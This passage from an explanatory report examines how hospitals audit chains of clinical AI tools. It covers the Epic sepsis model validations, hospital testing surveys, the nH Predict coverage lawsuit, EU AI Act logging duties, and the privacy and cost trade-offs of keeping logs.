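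### Nine versions of a chain in one year

The chain changes while an audit is under way. If a chain has four components, each supplier updates its product twice a year, and no two updates coincide, the eight updates give the hospital nine successive configurations in that year. An audit of 900 cases would then have only about 100 for each configuration.

If 10 of those 100 cases are wrong, the true error rate for that configuration could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. With all 900 cases and the same proportion of errors, the range would be 8% to 12%, but that would be the average for nine different chains, eight of which no longer exist. In Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy for men and women over periods of 18 days. The gap in AUROC briefly reached 0.311, enough to trigger a warning, and then shrank. They attributed the jump to small numbers of patients.

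The hospital could ask its suppliers to update on the same two days each year. That would leave three configurations, each with about 300 cases and a range of about 7% to 14%. But urgent corrections might have to wait, and it would be harder to tell which product caused a change in results after a joint update. The hospital could also keep a fixed set of test patients and run them through the whole chain after every update. This takes hours instead of months and shows whether the update changed any answers, but it can't detect a change in the hospital's patients.

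To do either, the hospital must know when an update happens. Craige, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that developers publish model information in versioned, machine-readable form through a standard interface. A program could then detect a new version and start the test automatically.

A chain can also change when no supplier has touched it, and an audit of the software alone would miss the change. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt sepsis models from two companies' published lists of inputs, because the companies' own models were not available. Models with the inputs of Epic, the record system company, lost 0.08 to 0.20 of AUROC over the years of the data, mainly because of a switch to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015. Models with the other company's inputs, which were more stable, lost only 0.02 to 0.05.

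### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known audit of a hospital AI tool concerns Epic's model for predicting sepsis. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers at the University of Michigan published a large test in 2021. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the AUROC in that test was 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in other external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because the results varied so much, no hospital could safely rely on another's test.

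In 2022, Epic released a second version that works differently and that each hospital system can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The old version ran silently alongside it for comparison.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
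|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, so Epic's customers have a better model than in 2021, but most alerts are still false. The results also overstate the share of sepsis cases the model catches early because, following Epic's advice, the test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all cases before sepsis begins.

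The counting method matters just as much. The last column of the table counts each hospital stay once. If an auditor instead counts every score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% are followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours. A nurse who receives repeated alerts sees a rate closer to this per-score figure, unless the hospital silences repeats, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

The score column is the most important one for a downstream program. A score of 30 is far above the 60% threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory, so a program that receives "sepsis score 30" from another hospital can't interpret it without knowing where it came from. Logging "version 2" isn't enough to identify the model, because each health system has its own tuned copy.

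Organisations did not quickly replace the first version after the 2021 test. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of those still using the first may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked, but an audit published elsewhere doesn't oblige them to test it.

### How many hospitals test their models

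MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals evaluated them for accuracy. The 61% figure is close to the 63% that evaluated all or most of their models that year. Including hospitals that evaluated only a few brings the total to 80%. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, 71% had evaluated all or most, and 79% did some checking after launch.

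This is real progress, but the figures are self-reported and reveal little about the quality of the testing. A hospital could answer yes whether it had compared 50 predictions with its records or run a six-month silent trial. In 2024, another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy, which is almost as worrying as a no. The survey also covered models one at a time. Nearly three quarters of hospitals said that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluation, typically an AI committee and department heads. Radiology might then test the detector and the pharmacy the ordering agent, with nobody responsible for what happens between them.

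The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up oversight of AI, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them after launch and share reports of safety incidents confidentially. A hospital could follow all of this advice for each product without ever running one patient's case through the whole chain. The most useful addition would be to make one named person responsible for each chain that can end in an order, including testing it from beginning to end.

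### The dispute over nH Predict

Outsiders who want to audit a chain may not get the records. nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, families of patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare plans sued the insurer, alleging that it used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with them.

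According to the complaint, patients and doctors who asked for the tool's reports were told that the information was proprietary. The families therefore relied on appeal outcomes, alleging that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That is disturbing if true, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because few patients appeal and those with the strongest cases are more likely to. If patients appealed 20 of 1,000 denials and won 18, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%.

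An auditor could settle the matter without the tool's code. For each patient, the auditor would need the length of stay the tool predicted, the date payment stopped, and any different date that the patient's doctor or the insurer's reviewer had proposed. If payment nearly always stopped on the predicted date, even when the doctor had argued for a longer stay, it would be hard to maintain that the tool was only a guide. If the dates often differed, the families' case would be much weaker.

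### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory for high-risk systems when its main duties start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. Under Article 12, a provider must build such a system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain, such as the input data and the people who verified a result, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so the provider of a clot detector has to work out which events are relevant.

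Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as hospitals. It also requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and to report serious risks and incidents.

These duties would make it much easier to trace the detector's flag soon after the scan, but six months is a short time in medicine. In the running example, the summarising model reads the report months later, and the order and the bleed come later still. A company could keep its logs for exactly six months and have none left when the investigation starts. The word "appropriate" in Article 19 gives regulators grounds to demand a longer period. For medical records, a sensible minimum would be to keep each log for as long as the entry it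 explains.

The duties also apply to each high-risk system separately. A general summarising tool may not count as high-risk, in which case the law would require logs from the detector at the start of the chain but not from the summarising tool that turned its finding into a history. The three articles also do not require different companies to use a common run number.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

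A full log creates another copy of sensitive patient data that someone could steal or misuse. Storing links to the data instead of copies removes most of this added risk. Noori and colleagues also suggest limiting who can read the log and protecting it as strictly as the patient's record.

Storage is probably a small part of the cost of keeping a log. The pilot in Bern produced 223,840 records for only 212 patients, more than 1,000 each, but a short record might take up only 5 kilobytes. At that size, even the 2.9 million records from New York would fit into 15 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The larger costs are connecting every supplier's product to the log and paying people to read it.

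MedLog allows short records for every call and detailed traces for only some. Random sampling works well for measuring error rates but poorly for preparing for investigations. If ten of 1,000 patients come to harm and a hospital keeps detailed traces for a random 5% of cases, it will probably have none for those ten. It would do better to keep every detailed trace for a limited time and delete it only if nobody has reported a problem. That time should be longer for high-risk drug orders, because the harm may take longer to appear.

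Companies have a fair claim to keep their models' inner workings secret, and sometimes their prompts too, since competitors could copy them. Most of the minimum record reveals neither. A version number, a score, a threshold and the text on a screen are facts about a patient's care, and the hospital has usually seen some of them already. To replace one output and re-run the later steps, an investigator needs to use the later models but doesn't need to own or inspect them. The supplier can run the test on its own computers while an independent auditor, bound to confidentiality, supplies the inputs and checks the results. A hospital has far more power to insist on this before it signs the contract than after a patient has been harmed.
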